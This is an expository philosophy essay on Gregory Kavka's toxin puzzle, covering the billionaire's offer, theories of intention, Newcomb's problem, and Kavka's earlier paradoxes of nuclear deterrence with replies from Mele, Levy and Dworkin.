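# Kavka's Toxin Puzzle: The 1983 Offer and Its Roots in the Paradoxes of Deterrence

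## The billionaire's offer and what its terms rule out

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action, the study of what it is to act, or intend to act, for a reason. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make the drinker painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If that person has the intention at midnight, they get the money and are then free not to drink the toxin.

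Gregory Kavka, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told this story in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a four-page paper in the journal *Analysis*. He concluded that the nature of intentions makes the money extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to win. The puzzle came out of a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge about Kavka's 1978 article on deterrence, in which the intention at issue was to strike back if attacked.

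### Intentions and the reasons for them

An intention here is a settled commitment to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses of the word: intending to do something in the future, doing one thing with the intention of doing another, and doing something intentionally. The billionaire is paying for an intention about the future, which a person can have before she does anything to carry it out. Even a strong desire to do something is not enough for an intention to do it. Someone who intends to drink the toxin tomorrow has decided to drink it, is disposed not to reconsider, and plans other things around it, for instance by cancelling dinner.

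The intention in Kavka's 1978 article was conditional, an intention to do something if a certain condition comes about. Ferrero's *Conditional Intentions* (2009) distinguishes two meanings of "If they attack, we will retaliate." The speaker may be predicting that an attack would lead her to form an intention, or she may be reporting an intention she already has, to retaliate if attacked. She has a conditional intention only in the second case, and she has it before anyone attacks. If an attack becomes impossible, the intention is moot, but she has not carried it out. Ferrero's example is a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive. She would not carry out that intention by killing him. The billionaire, by contrast, wants an unconditional intention to drink the toxin.

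A person's reasons for intending to do something are usually just her reasons for doing it. A patient intends to see the dentist because of what the visit will do for her teeth. But the two kinds of reason are different. A reason for acting is a feature or consequence of an act that counts in favor of doing it. A reason for intending is a benefit of having the intention, and it can exist even when nothing counts in favor of the act. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) mentions a mild case, in which a person settles now between two options to put the matter out of her mind and get on with something important. She gets that benefit from deciding, whatever happens later, though presumably she also has some reason to do what she settles on. In the toxin offer, as *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) describes it, the recipient seems to have an excellent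 reason to intend to drink and no reason at all to drink.

### The timetable and the terms

Most of this depends on the order of events. The recipient signs the contract today, and at midnight a brain scanner registers whether she intends to drink the toxin. By 10 a.m. she can check whether the million dollars is in her account. She doesn't drink the toxin or leave it until that afternoon. Her choice then can't affect whether she was paid, so the money gives her no reason to drink.

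Kavka gives her expert relatives to remove her doubts. Her spouse, a biochemist, confirms that the toxin causes only one bad day. This rules out fear as an explanation, since she would gladly suffer a day's illness if that were what it took to get a million dollars. The example would not work if the toxin were deadly or pleasant. Goldstein and Cave, in *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem*, point out that someone might happily drink a toxin that was mild enough. Her daughter, a lawyer, checks the documents and finds that payment depends on the intention alone.

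The scanner is there to make bluffing useless. The recipient is a cognitive scientist who studied under its inventor, and she has no doubt that it will detect the intention to drink if and only if she has it. She is free to change her mind after the money arrives, so the billionaire attaches no penalty to not drinking the toxin. A penalty would give her a reason to drink, and the puzzle would disappear. Rudy-Hiller adds the condition that she is not a masochist, because a masochist would have a reason to drink unrelated to the money.

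### The plans that fail

She signs gleefully, planning to collect the million without drinking the toxin. Then she realizes that if this is still her plan at midnight, the scanner will detect that she does not intend to drink. Perhaps, then, she will have to drink it after all, which would be well worth the money. But drinking cannot really be necessary, because the money will either be in her account or not by ten in the morning, before she is due to drink.

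So she decides to form the intention now and change her mind after midnight. Goldstein and Cave explain why this fails. Her plan has two parts, intending at midnight to drink and then not drinking. Intending the whole plan means intending each part, so she already intends not to drink. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend to drink. The contract lets her change her mind after sincerely intending to drink, as people sometimes do, but she has planned the change in advance.

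The contract's terms rule out her son's suggestion, though they caused neither of the earlier failures. Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, advises her to bind herself today so that tomorrow she will have a reason to drink that does not depend on the billionaire. She could promise to drink to someone who would never release her from the promise, sign away all her assets, including the million, to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink, or hire a hitman to kill her unless she drinks. Any of these ought to work. With a hitman waiting, she would have an excellent reason to drink and could easily intend to do it. She would become rich and be miserable for a day. But her daughter has read the contract closely, and it forbids arranging such outside incentives. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, and forgetting the main facts of the situation.

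The ban on forgetting matters more than one might expect, because it excludes a plan that would otherwise win the money. Mele imagines a recipient who arranges tonight for the toxin to be in tomorrow's afternoon tea and is confident that he will have forgotten this by then. At midnight he can intend to drink the toxin unknowingly with his tea the next day, even though he is convinced that he will have a reason only to drink tea, not to drink toxin. Mele concludes that the billionaire's stipulations account for part of the difficulty, and that the story alone doesn't establish a law about all possible intentions. This seems right, and it is a reason to distinguish the contract's exclusions from the obstacles that would remain under any contract.

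The ban on hypnosis similarly requires the recipient to form the intention in the ordinary way, by making up her mind. Rudy-Hiller distinguishes conditions that make an intention impossible from conditions that only make it impossible to form rationally. A hypnotist might give the recipient an intention that she could never have reached by thinking about what to do.

The contract lets the recipient make a promise to herself, which could help someone who takes pride in keeping such promises whatever the circumstances. Kavka stipulates that the recipient is not like that. With midnight close, she panics, grits her teeth and mutters "I will drink that toxin" over and over. The contract allows this too, but she can recite the words, aloud or in her head, without committing herself to anything. Kavka ends the story there, without saying whether she got the money.

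### What the outcomes are worth

We can assign the million a value of 100 and the illness a value of −10, and assume the scanner is as accurate as the recipient believes. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Intends at midnight | Does not intend at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks in the afternoon | 90 | −10 |
| Does not drink | 100 | 0 |

Not drinking is better by 10 in either column, whether or not she has been paid. Intending is better by 100 in either row, whether or not she goes on to drink. Both comparisons are sound, and together they favor the 100 in the lower left corner. Goldstein and Cave call this outcome the jackpot and insist that it is logically possible, since intending to do something never guarantees doing it, just as a high jumper can intend to clear the bar and fail. A person who sincerely intended at midnight to drink, then changed her mind at breakfast, would have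 won it. But the recipient cannot aim at it, because that is the plan that has already failed. She would settle for the 90. Oddly, that seems out of reach as well, although it requires only that she intend something she is perfectly able to do and then do it.

A less reliable scanner changes the expected payoffs, but the problem remains. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the illness is as bad as losing 10, and the scanner is right with probability *p*, whatever the recipient's state of mind. If she intends to drink and does, she can expect 100*p* − 10. If she neither intends to drink nor drinks, she can expect 100(1 − *p*), because the scanner may wrongly detect an intention. At *p* = 0.55 both options are worth 45, and with any better scanner intending to drink is worth more, even if she has to drink. In general, the break-even accuracy is one half plus the harm of the illness divided by twice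 the value of the prize.

These sums adapt a model from Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*. The one difference from Kavka's set-up is that the recipient states an intention and a lie detector judges whether the statement is true. The model therefore needs two accuracy figures, one for catching lies and one for accepting true statements. In Wapner's worked example, the prize is 1,000,000, the illness costs 100,000, and the machine catches 80% of lies and accepts 90% of truths. Someone who intends to drink and says so can expect 800,000. If she intends to drink but denies it, she can expect 700,000, because the billionaire pays if the machine catches her lie and so reveals her intention. Someone who doesn't intend to drink can expect 100,000 by admitting it and 200,000 by lying.

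Wapner assumes that whoever intends to drink goes on to do it, since he subtracts the cost of the illness in both cases where the person intends to drink. If she changed her mind, she would save the 100,000. The machine's accuracy therefore affects how much the intention is worth at midnight but not the choice in the afternoon, when leaving the toxin alone is still better by the same amount. Wapner accepts that his model recommends something a rational person cannot bring herself to do, and he falls back on lying and hoping the machine makes an error. He considers real lie detection, which he puts at 70 to 80% accurate, good enough for an actual experiment, though he knew of none.

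### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

Shortly before the muttering, the recipient tries to persuade herself that she must drink to be paid, even though the payment would come first. Kavka has her remember Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and introduced to philosophers by Robert Nozick. Gardner gave Nozick space to restate it and reply to readers in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices presents two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being has predicted that the chooser will take only that box, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. She chooses after the being has made its prediction and either filled the second box or left it empty. People who take only the second box almost always find the million there,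 which seems a good reason to do the same. But the contents are already fixed when she chooses, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the second alone, which seems a good reason to take both. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 would have taken only the second box and 37 both.

The recipient wants the same kind of record. If earlier recipients had won if and only if they drank, she might believe that drinking was somehow required. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that she is the first person to receive the offer. In an alternative that Kavka adds in brackets, there were earlier recipients, and the winners drank less often than the losers. That would be worse than no evidence, since drinking would be a sign of having lost.

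A favourable record probably should not have moved her anyway. Nozick describes a man who may have inherited a fatal gene that also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic, but he chooses professional baseball because that would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning perfectly wild, because the man's career cannot alter who his father was. Similarly, drinking the toxin in the afternoon cannot alter a reading taken the previous midnight.

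The two problems have much in common. Burgess (2010), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, says they are alike because one can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. Some of Gardner's readers also thought of the recipient's second plan. They would try to decide on one box while the being was still gathering its data, and hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor. The same break-even formula also applies to both problems. With the $1,000 in place of the cost of the illness, it gives an accuracy of 0.5005, the figure that many of Gardner's readers had worked out for themselves.

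The main difference is that the million depends on a forecast of a choice in Newcomb's problem and on a reading of a present state in the billionaire's offer. Newcomb's being may measure the chooser's brain first, as Nozick allows, but if it expects her to take one box and she takes both, it has made a mistake. If the recipient intends at midnight to drink and leaves the toxin alone the next day, the billionaire's scanner was still right. Goldstein and Cave notice that the toxin story involves no prediction and judge the difference insignificant, but their own remarks suggest that it matters. They grant that nobody could win both the million and the $1,000 against a predictor guaranteed to be right, whereas someone could still intend to drink and then not drink, however perfect the scanner is.

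The two problems also differ in timing. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, notes that the toxin offer explicitly requires an early decision, while Newcomb's chooser appears to decide only once she is in front of the boxes (though Spohn thinks this appearance is misleading). Newcomb's chooser also doesn't know what the second box contains, so taking it alone can at least give her evidence that it holds the million. The recipient of the toxin offer can check her bank balance from ten that morning, so by the afternoon she can already know whether she has been paid, and drinking the toxin would give her no further evidence about it.

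## Why a rational person seems unable to intend to drink

The recipient's plans fail one after another, but that doesn't prove that every plan must fail. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, turns Kavka's explanation into a general argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. By tomorrow afternoon the recipient will either have the million or not, whatever she does then.
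2. So she will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. She will have a substantial reason not to drink it, because it will make her ill.
4. She knows all this tonight.
5. A person cannot intend to do something if she rightly believes that she will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
6. So she cannot form the intention tonight.
7. So she cannot win the million.

The terms of the offer guarantee 1, 3 and 4. Anyone who thinks the money can be won has to reject either the inference from 1 to 2 or the general claim about intention in 5.

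The inference from 1 to 2 assumes that only the results of drinking could give the recipient a reason to drink. The philosopher David Gauthier denies this, because he thinks drinking can be rational as part of a plan that was rational to adopt. If he is right, she has a good reason to drink, and 5 doesn't apply to her.

The inference also depends on the offer being made only once. In *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle*, Pittard is sympathetic to Kavka's conclusion about a single offer but thinks repeated offers are different. In his version, the billionaire tosses a coin many times. On heads, the recipient, Verity, gets a vial of toxin and no money. On tails, she gets a million if and only if she would have drunk the toxin had the coin landed heads. Pittard argues that if Verity is fully rational and drinks once, she thereby settles on drinking whenever she is in the same position, which makes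 it true that she would drink on later tosses.

Under standard causal decision theory, which counts only the difference an act makes, Verity still has no reason to drink, because her rational future self would make the same choice whatever she did today. Pittard replies with another case, in which two perfectly rational people sit in separate rooms, each with a button that gives a mild shock, and both win a million if at least one of them presses. If pressing is rational, each can be certain that the other will press, so her own press makes no difference. Yet it seems obvious that each should press. The example is a good one, but it doesn't help Kavka's recipient, who has no later offers to consider.

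### What Kavka took an intention to be

Kavka supports the claim about intention in 5 with an account of what intentions are. He views them as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its possible consequences that the person values. He leaves open exactly how an intention has to relate to those reasons. The recipient values nothing about drinking the toxin or its consequences, so she has nothing to base the disposition on. If an intention were instead an inner performance or an order to oneself, she could perform it or give the order at midnight. If it were simply a decision, and decisions were acts of will entirely under her control, she could just decide.

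Kavka argues that people can't intend whatever they want to, because their reasons for acting constrain them, just as evidence constrains what they can believe. Suppose the billionaire had offered a million dollars for believing, at midnight, that the hall light is on. Someone who can see that it is off won't come to believe it is on by thinking about the money. But she could change the evidence by switching the light on. Hiring the hitman would likewise have changed the recipient's reasons.

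The comparison with belief is only approximate, because intending is more voluntary. Someone with equally good reasons to take either of two routes home can pick one, but a person can't pick which of two incompatible theories to believe when the evidence for each is equally good. Kavka allows for this when he calls intentions partly volitional. But the recipient's reasons rule out drinking the toxin, so it isn't among the options she can pick from.

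### Two ways of judging one intention

Kavka's other diagnosis is that reasons for intending to do something can differ from reasons for doing it. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, had explained how this can happen. A deliberately formed intention is the end of one act, forming the intention, and the beginning of another, the intended act. We can judge the intention as part of either act, and the two judgments usually agree. They differ in the toxin case because forming the intention earns a million dollars, while carrying it out brings only a day's illness.

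Kavka says that when the judgments conflict, the recipient can't be rational in her action, her intention and her beliefs all at once. If she intended to drink and did so, her action would be irrational. If she didn't intend to drink, she would lack an intention well worth having. She could have both the intention and a reason to act on it if she persuaded herself that she had to drink to be paid, but then she would hold a false belief against all her evidence.

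According to Levy, Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning, concludes that the million gives the recipient no reason to intend to drink, only a reason to cause herself to have that intention. The comparison with belief supports Bratman's view. A bribe to believe that the light is on is a reason to get oneself to believe it, but it isn't evidence about the light. If Bratman is right, Kavka's two sets of reasons don't conflict, because they are reasons for different things.

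People do, however, seem to consider the benefits of an intention while making up their minds. Rudy-Hiller gives the example of someone who needs help now and can get it only by sincerely intending to help in return later. Another person might choose an option because she expects to stick to it more firmly. Neither seems to be manipulating herself from the outside. But both would normally also have some reason for the act, if only gratitude in the first case, so these examples don't show that a benefit of intending could produce an intention by itself. On either description, the recipient can't reach the intention just by thinking about whether to drink.

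### Intending something for no reason

People sometimes intend to do things for no reason. A man may decide to walk home on the left side of the street tonight without preferring that side. If this is possible, the recipient's lack of a reason to drink can't fully explain why he seems unable to intend to drink.

In his 1978 discussion of retaliation, Kavka accepted this and agreed that such people need not be irrational. He replied that it would be irrational to intend something for no reason while recognizing significant reasons against it. He keeps this qualification in the 1983 paper, where he says that a person can't intend what she has no reason to do, at least when she has substantial reasons not to do it.

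The illness is therefore essential to the argument. If the vial contained water, the recipient could presumably decide at midnight to drink it the next afternoon, for no particular reason, and collect the million. But the reply shows only that intending to drink the toxin would be irrational, while the argument requires that it be impossible.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

Kavka claimed that without exotic tricks, the recipient cannot form the intention to drink the toxin, but he hedged the claim by adding "(or have extreme difficulty doing so)."

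The intention might be psychologically hard to form, just as holding one's breath for three minutes is hard. If so, a few unusual people might win the money. In 1978 Kavka granted that some exceptional people might be able to give themselves a disposition to act merely by pledging to act.

A stronger claim is that an intention to drink is conceptually impossible for someone who understands the offer, because no mental state they could have would count as one. Practice and willpower would then be useless, and the scanner would have no intention to detect.

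It might also be possible to form the intention but irrational to do so. In that case, the recipient could still win through a lapse in her own rationality, because the billionaire pays for the intention whether or not it is rational. The lapse would not count if she had arranged it with one of the banned gimmicks.

To conclude that nobody in her position can win, Kavka needs intending to drink to be impossible, not just irrational. But his 1978 argument was about rational intentions. He said that a disposition produced by a pledge would not count as a *rational* intention, because the person's view of the reasons for the act had not caused or justified it. In 1983 he made the link with reasons part of his account of intention itself, which let him say that the recipient cannot intend to drink at all. This change is probably the weakest point in his argument, because he gave little independent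 support for it, and the puzzle supports it only if we already agree that the money can't be won.

Levy thinks it is rational to intend to drink, since the intention pays so well, but he denies that the intention must therefore be possible. He also leaves open whether the intention is impossible if drinking is irrational.

### Believing it irrational and believing it won't happen

Levy mentions another version of the key premise, on which a person cannot intend to do what she knows she will not do. The recipient seems unable to intend to drink on either version, because she believes that drinking would be irrational and also expects not to drink. The two versions can give different results only for someone whose actions don't follow her judgment.

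Suppose a smoker believes that she ought not to smoke at tonight's party but foresees that she will, and buys a pack on the way. She plainly intends to smoke. So people can intend what they believe to be irrational, if "irrational" means contrary to their own best judgment. The version about knowledge allows for her intention, because she expects to smoke.

This example does not refute Levy's claim as he words it, because he is talking about acts that a person has no good reason to do. The smoker looks forward to her cigarette, while nothing tempts the recipient to drink the toxin. Rudy-Hiller thinks people can also intend acts they believe have no justification at all, which would refute Levy's wording too. He cites weak-willed people and people who pursue what they believe is bad. These cases are harder to assess, because someone who wants to do a bad thing may still see something attractive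 in it.

Now suppose the smoker tries to intend *not* to smoke. She believes abstaining is rational, so a ban on intending what one thinks irrational doesn't apply. But if she knows she will give in, a ban on intending what one knows one won't do does rule out her intention. This seems too strict, since people who have often failed to give up smoking still seem able to resolve sincerely to do it. Rudy-Hiller notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought it possible to intend something while fully believing that one won't do it.

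Mele proposes the weaker condition that, unconscious intentions aside, a person cannot intend to do something while convinced that she won't even try. The smoker can intend to abstain because she expects to try and fail, but the recipient can't intend to drink the toxin because she doesn't expect to try. This condition fits the examples better than the others that concern belief about one's future conduct.

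The recipient can't remove the obstacle by deciding to drink. People usually expect to do what they have decided to do, but even if she had the intention at midnight, she would have an excellent reason to drop it once the money arrived and no reason to keep it. She can foresee this tonight, so imagining that she has already decided doesn't change her prediction. Expecting to be irrational tomorrow doesn't help either. Mele points out that even irrational people have their reasons for what they do intentionally, and if the recipient's will weakened, she would presumably be less likely to drink.

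### A man who could win

To show that his condition explains more than Kavka's, Mele needs an example of someone who has no reason to drink the toxin but expects to drink it. In his earlier example, a man arranges to forget that the toxin is in his tea, but this breaks the contract, and the man drinks the toxin unintentionally. So Mele invents Ted, who drinks any non-fatal liquid toxin that comes near him. At first Ted mistook toxins for water or iced tea. When he became more careful, he started drinking them in his sleep. Eventually he discovered that an evil genius was determined to make him drink them one way or another.

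Neither the genius nor Ted cares whether Ted drinks intentionally. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to be ill anyway, so he might as well intend to drink and get a million dollars. He decides to stir the toxin into a milkshake just after noon the next day. He knows that he will have no reason to drink it, but he will have no reason to drop the intention either, because he would still get ill. Mele compares this to tossing a coin to choose between equally good options, since Ted has to drink either way and uses the offer to decide how.

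Rudy-Hiller uses a more ordinary case to answer the objection that nobody can intend what she believes will happen regardless. Laura, who has Tourette syndrome, realizes during a philosophy talk that she will start cursing involuntarily within a minute. She decides to curse at once, perhaps to feel more in control, and does so intentionally. The example shows that people can intend what they believe is inevitable, but it supports only that part of Ted's story because Laura, unlike Ted, has a reason for what she does.

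If Ted's case is possible, Kavka was wrong that intentions are always based on reasons for the act. It is less clear that the case refutes the narrower claim in 5, which covers only acts that a person has a substantial reason not to do. Mele considers a man who can't swim and would win a million dollars by swimming the English Channel. On one view of reasons, he has no reason to swim it because he knows he can't. Ted can't avoid the toxin, so on this view he has no reason not to drink it, and 5 doesn't apply to him. If reasons don't depend on ability, Ted does have a reason not to drink, and 5 is false.

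Ted's case also counts against Kavka's claim that something has to give way when the two kinds of reason diverge. Mele argues that it is rational for Ted to intend at midnight to drink. The next day the intention is no longer positively rational, but it isn't irrational either, since giving it up would gain him nothing. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) returns to both of Kavka's diagnoses but mainly criticizes Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who both defend sticking to such plans.

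These corrections are modest. Mele thinks that people intentionally do what they intend for no reason only when they are convinced that they will do it whatever they intend. He takes the need for someone as strange as Ted as evidence that intentions and reasons for acting are normally closely connected. Kavka suggested to Mele that such a person might not be so far-fetched in cases of deterrence. For instance, a president might believe that his generals would retaliate whatever he ordered.

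### Whether a motive is enough

Rudy-Hiller accepts that Ted could win but thinks Mele's explanation is incomplete. If the recipient can't intend to drink because she is convinced she won't try, that conviction also needs explaining. He thinks she is convinced because she can't see what would move her to drink. He proposes that a person cannot intend to do something if she believes she will have no *motivating reason* that could explain her doing it intentionally. A motivating reason is the state of mind that moves someone to act, whether or not it justifies the act. For example, a murderer's motive can explain the murder without excusing it.

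This condition allows for weakness of will. The smoker's craving gives her a motive to smoke, even if she thinks it is a bad reason. The recipient will have no motive for drinking the toxin and knows it. The condition also isn't very demanding, since people don't need to have an explanation of their future conduct ready, as long as they don't believe there will be none.

Ted's case is harder to explain because he doesn't want to drink, either for its own sake or as a means to anything else. Rudy-Hiller proposes that Ted's motive is the intention itself, together with the absence of any reason to revoke it. He defends this by noting that people sometimes act out of sheer willfulness, just because they have decided to.

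That may be true, but if a bare intention can serve as a motive, it is not obvious why the recipient couldn't have one too. She could say that she was drinking because she had decided to. Unlike Ted, though, she would have a good reason to change her mind before the afternoon, because she could still avoid the illness. That reason seems to be what stops her, which is close to Kavka's own qualification about substantial reasons against the act.

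## Kavka's 1978 paradoxes about intending to retaliate

In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence," Kavka had described people who could lose their country because they had trouble forming an intention, much as the recipient in the toxin puzzle misses out on a million dollars if he can't intend to drink the toxin. He started from the strategic idea that weaknesses such as irrationality, having fewer options or lacking information can help a defender deter an attack. The economist Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls hitting on this idea as a graduate student, from reviews of a game theory book he hadn't read. An army that has burned the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its opponent has to take its threat to fight seriously. Similarly, a small country may avoid invasion if it is disposed to resist any invader, even suicidally.

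Kavka asked whether such threats are moral. Suppose a defender intends to retaliate if attacked but knows that retaliating would be wrong, perhaps because it would kill people who had no part in the attack. The intention looks evil, yet if it deters the attack, it prevents a terrible wrong and nobody gets hurt.

Whether retaliating would be wrong is a different question from whether it would be rational. In a 1987 book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka pointed out that a government that wanted revenge and cared nothing for foreigners might be quite rational to destroy the country that had just destroyed its own, though it would still be acting wrongly.

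### Nation N

Kavka's main example is nation N, one of two nuclear superpowers. N sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable way to prevent its rival from attacking it or blackmailing its way to world domination. N is confident that a sincere threat will work but fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. N also knows that if its rival destroyed it in a surprise attack, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

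Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense, she probably has to intend, conditionally, to inflict a harmful sanction on innocent people.
2. This intention would very likely deter the offense.
3. The offense and the sanction would both do very great harm, in roughly similar amounts, or the sanction would do less.
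4. If the offense occurred, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

Suppose an attack on N would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 20% if N does not intend to retaliate and 1% if it does. Without the intention, N would not retaliate, so the expected death toll is 20 million. With the intention, the expected toll is 2 million, even if N is certain to retaliate when attacked. When an attack and the retaliation would kill equal numbers, the intention saves lives on average as long as it more than halves the chance of an attack.

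N fits condition 3 badly because a retaliation that might end the human race is hardly similar in size to the attack. In 1987 Kavka replaced the comparison of harms with a requirement that suits the example better. It says that a utilitarian assessment, which weighs everyone's benefits and harms by their probability, must substantially favor having the intention.

Kavka's argument also needs the moral assumption that when a very great deal is at stake, such as a very large number of lives, one should perform the most useful act, meaning the one with the best expected consequences. He restricts this assumption in three ways. The agent must be trying to prevent great harm, not just to produce benefits. People must be likely to suffer serious injustices if she does anything else. And the most useful act must carry at most a small risk of her doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately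 killing innocent people.

The restriction on risk is meant for absolutists, who think that inherently evil acts are wrong whatever the consequences. N doesn't kill anyone by forming an intention, so an absolutist who forbids only the killing can accept the assumption. Kavka admits that absolutists who also forbid intending an evil act or knowingly risking one can still reject his argument.

### Right to intend but wrong to do

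It can therefore be right to form an intention to do something one knows would be wrong. By condition 4, it would be wrong for N to retaliate. But forming the intention to retaliate is probably necessary, and very likely sufficient, to prevent the attack, so by the assumption it is right for N to form it.

This contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which says that it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do. Kavka thought the principle so obvious that philosophers rarely stated it, though he found it at least implicitly in Aquinas, Kant and Bentham. We think no better of a would-be murderer because his victim dies of a heart attack before he can strike. If he changes his mind instead, we think he has corrected a moral failing. Conditional intentions seem no different, since a man who intends to kill his neighbor at the next insult isn't excused because the neighbor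 stays polite.

But this man would want to kill his neighbor if the insult came. N forms a deterrent intention, which is meant to prevent the situation in which N would act on it. N wants to have the intention but may have no desire to retaliate. This isn't a complete defense, because N also accepts some risk that it will retaliate, and the size of that risk matters.

Intentions usually matter because people act on them. Some also have what Kavka calls autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone carries out the intention. N's intention to retaliate can deter its rival even if N never launches a missile. Under the Wrongful Intentions Principle, whether an intention is wrong depends only on the intended act, so the principle leaves out the autonomous effects, which matter most in N's case.

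### The prison of virtue

A good and rational agent in N's position would therefore want to form the intention, but Kavka argues that she can't. A good agent treats the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive for her, and it would be irrational for her to be disposed to retaliate anyway. Pledging to retaliate would only be an attempt to form the intention, like the muttering in the toxin story. A vengeful leader who wanted to punish the attackers however much it harmed others could easily form the intention.

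This violates the Right-Good Principle, which says that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. One might object that forming the intention can't be right for someone who can't form it. In 1987 Kavka restated the paradox to say that forming it would be right for such agents "if they could," which seems to concede part of the objection. It is still odd that a good person's virtue should stop her from forming the intention, when she lacks neither knowledge nor goodwill.

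Kavka's claim that an intention is both the end of one act and the beginning of another helps to explain the conflict. Forming the intention protects the country, and we are judging it as the end of that act when we say that N should have it, but as the beginning of a massacre when we say that a good agent couldn't.

### Corrupting oneself

If a good agent ought to have the intention to retaliate but can't have it while she remains good, she may be right to try to make herself worse. Kavka accepts this conclusion too. It contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, under which it is wrong to deliberately lose or reduce one's own moral virtue.

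Kavka's agent can't just decide to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. She would have to start some process, such as a reeducation program, and hope that it changed her. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrolls at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Strategists had already considered handing retaliation over to someone known to be vengeful, or to an automatic machine, but Kavka's agent hands it over to her future self.

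In doing so, she knowingly takes a risk that she will later kill deliberately, like a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang. A driver who speeds to the hospital with a sick passenger, by contrast, risks killing someone by accident.

Thomas Nagel had argued that justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because a person whose sacrifice was justified would be preserving her integrity. Kavka agrees that this would follow if wrongdoing were the only way to lose one's virtue. But a person can also lose it by doing something permissible that later makes her worse. This answers Nagel, because the decision is justified when she makes it and her character becomes bad only afterwards.

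A more practical objection is that a good person should just bluff. A bluff would probably fail in a Special Deterrent Situation, but so might her attempt to become wicked. Kavka replies that she can do both. She can bluff while she tries to change, and keep bluffing if she fails. With enough lives at stake, even a small improvement in the chance of deterrence would be worthwhile. This seems right, provided that the attempt doesn't expose the bluff or make her dangerous in other ways.

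Kavka also considers leaders who are already partly corrupt and intend to retaliate. If their intention prevents an attack, it would be wrong for them to reform. This version is more realistic because the leaders don't have to corrupt themselves deliberately.

Kavka acknowledges that these conclusions are uncomfortable. Someone who refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen seems too concerned with his own purity. If someone does corrupt himself, we may wonder how good he was to begin with. Kavka thinks we are inclined to admire most a person who sincerely tries to become worse and fails.

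### The case for the Wrongful Intentions Principle

Several philosophers answered Kavka by defending the principle, though some of their examples were not relevant. Douglas Lackey imagined someone who intends to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets, but is unlikely ever to meet one. Kavka agreed that this intention is wrong, but it prevents nothing, so the example has little bearing on N.

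Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, has a much better argument. He compares two imaginary defenses, each able to turn back half the incoming missiles. The autoretaliator, which he borrows from Kavka, redirects the missiles to enemy cities, while the bounce-back device can only return them to their launch sites. If many launch sites are near cities, the two devices may put civilians at the same risk, but Dworkin still thinks that only the bounce-back device is permissible.

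His reason is that the autoretaliator's owner needs those civilians to be in danger. If the enemy moved its people out of the cities, the owner would have to find a way to aim at them again, or his threat would be empty. The bounce-back device would work just as well if the enemy moved all its missiles to a desert. Someone who intends to retaliate against cities is like the autoretaliator's owner, since he too uses the risk to civilians as his means of preventing an attack.

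Kavka replied that this difference may show who is the better person, but not that the autoretaliator's owner acts wrongly. If dynamite is about to explode in a room, a person may throw it out of the window even though it could injure people passing by. But the example doesn't really answer Dworkin's point. The person throwing the dynamite doesn't need the passersby and would be glad to find the street empty, so he resembles the owner of the bounce-back device. A closer parallel would be someone who keeps a stranger's children in his house so that nobody will dare to bomb it. Most of us would object to that even if it made a bombing very unlikely.

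Dworkin adds that we must be able to justify a threat to the people it endangers, and he doubts that anyone could show Soviet civilians that they gain from being targets. Kavka thinks this asks too much, because we can justify a quarantine without showing that the people confined benefit overall. Dworkin also thinks it is worse to put people at risk of intended harm than of accidental harm. Kavka answers that we accept private families although they lead to deliberate violence against thousands of children every year. But families don't do good by means of this violence, so the example has the same weakness as the dynamite example.

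Dworkin therefore seems right that a calculation of risks leaves out something objectionable about N's intention, but it is less clear that this should outweigh millions of lives. His own position also has awkward results. He accepts that it would be permissible to use a device that deflected missiles onto the citizens of Switzerland, as long as nobody needed the Swiss to be in danger.

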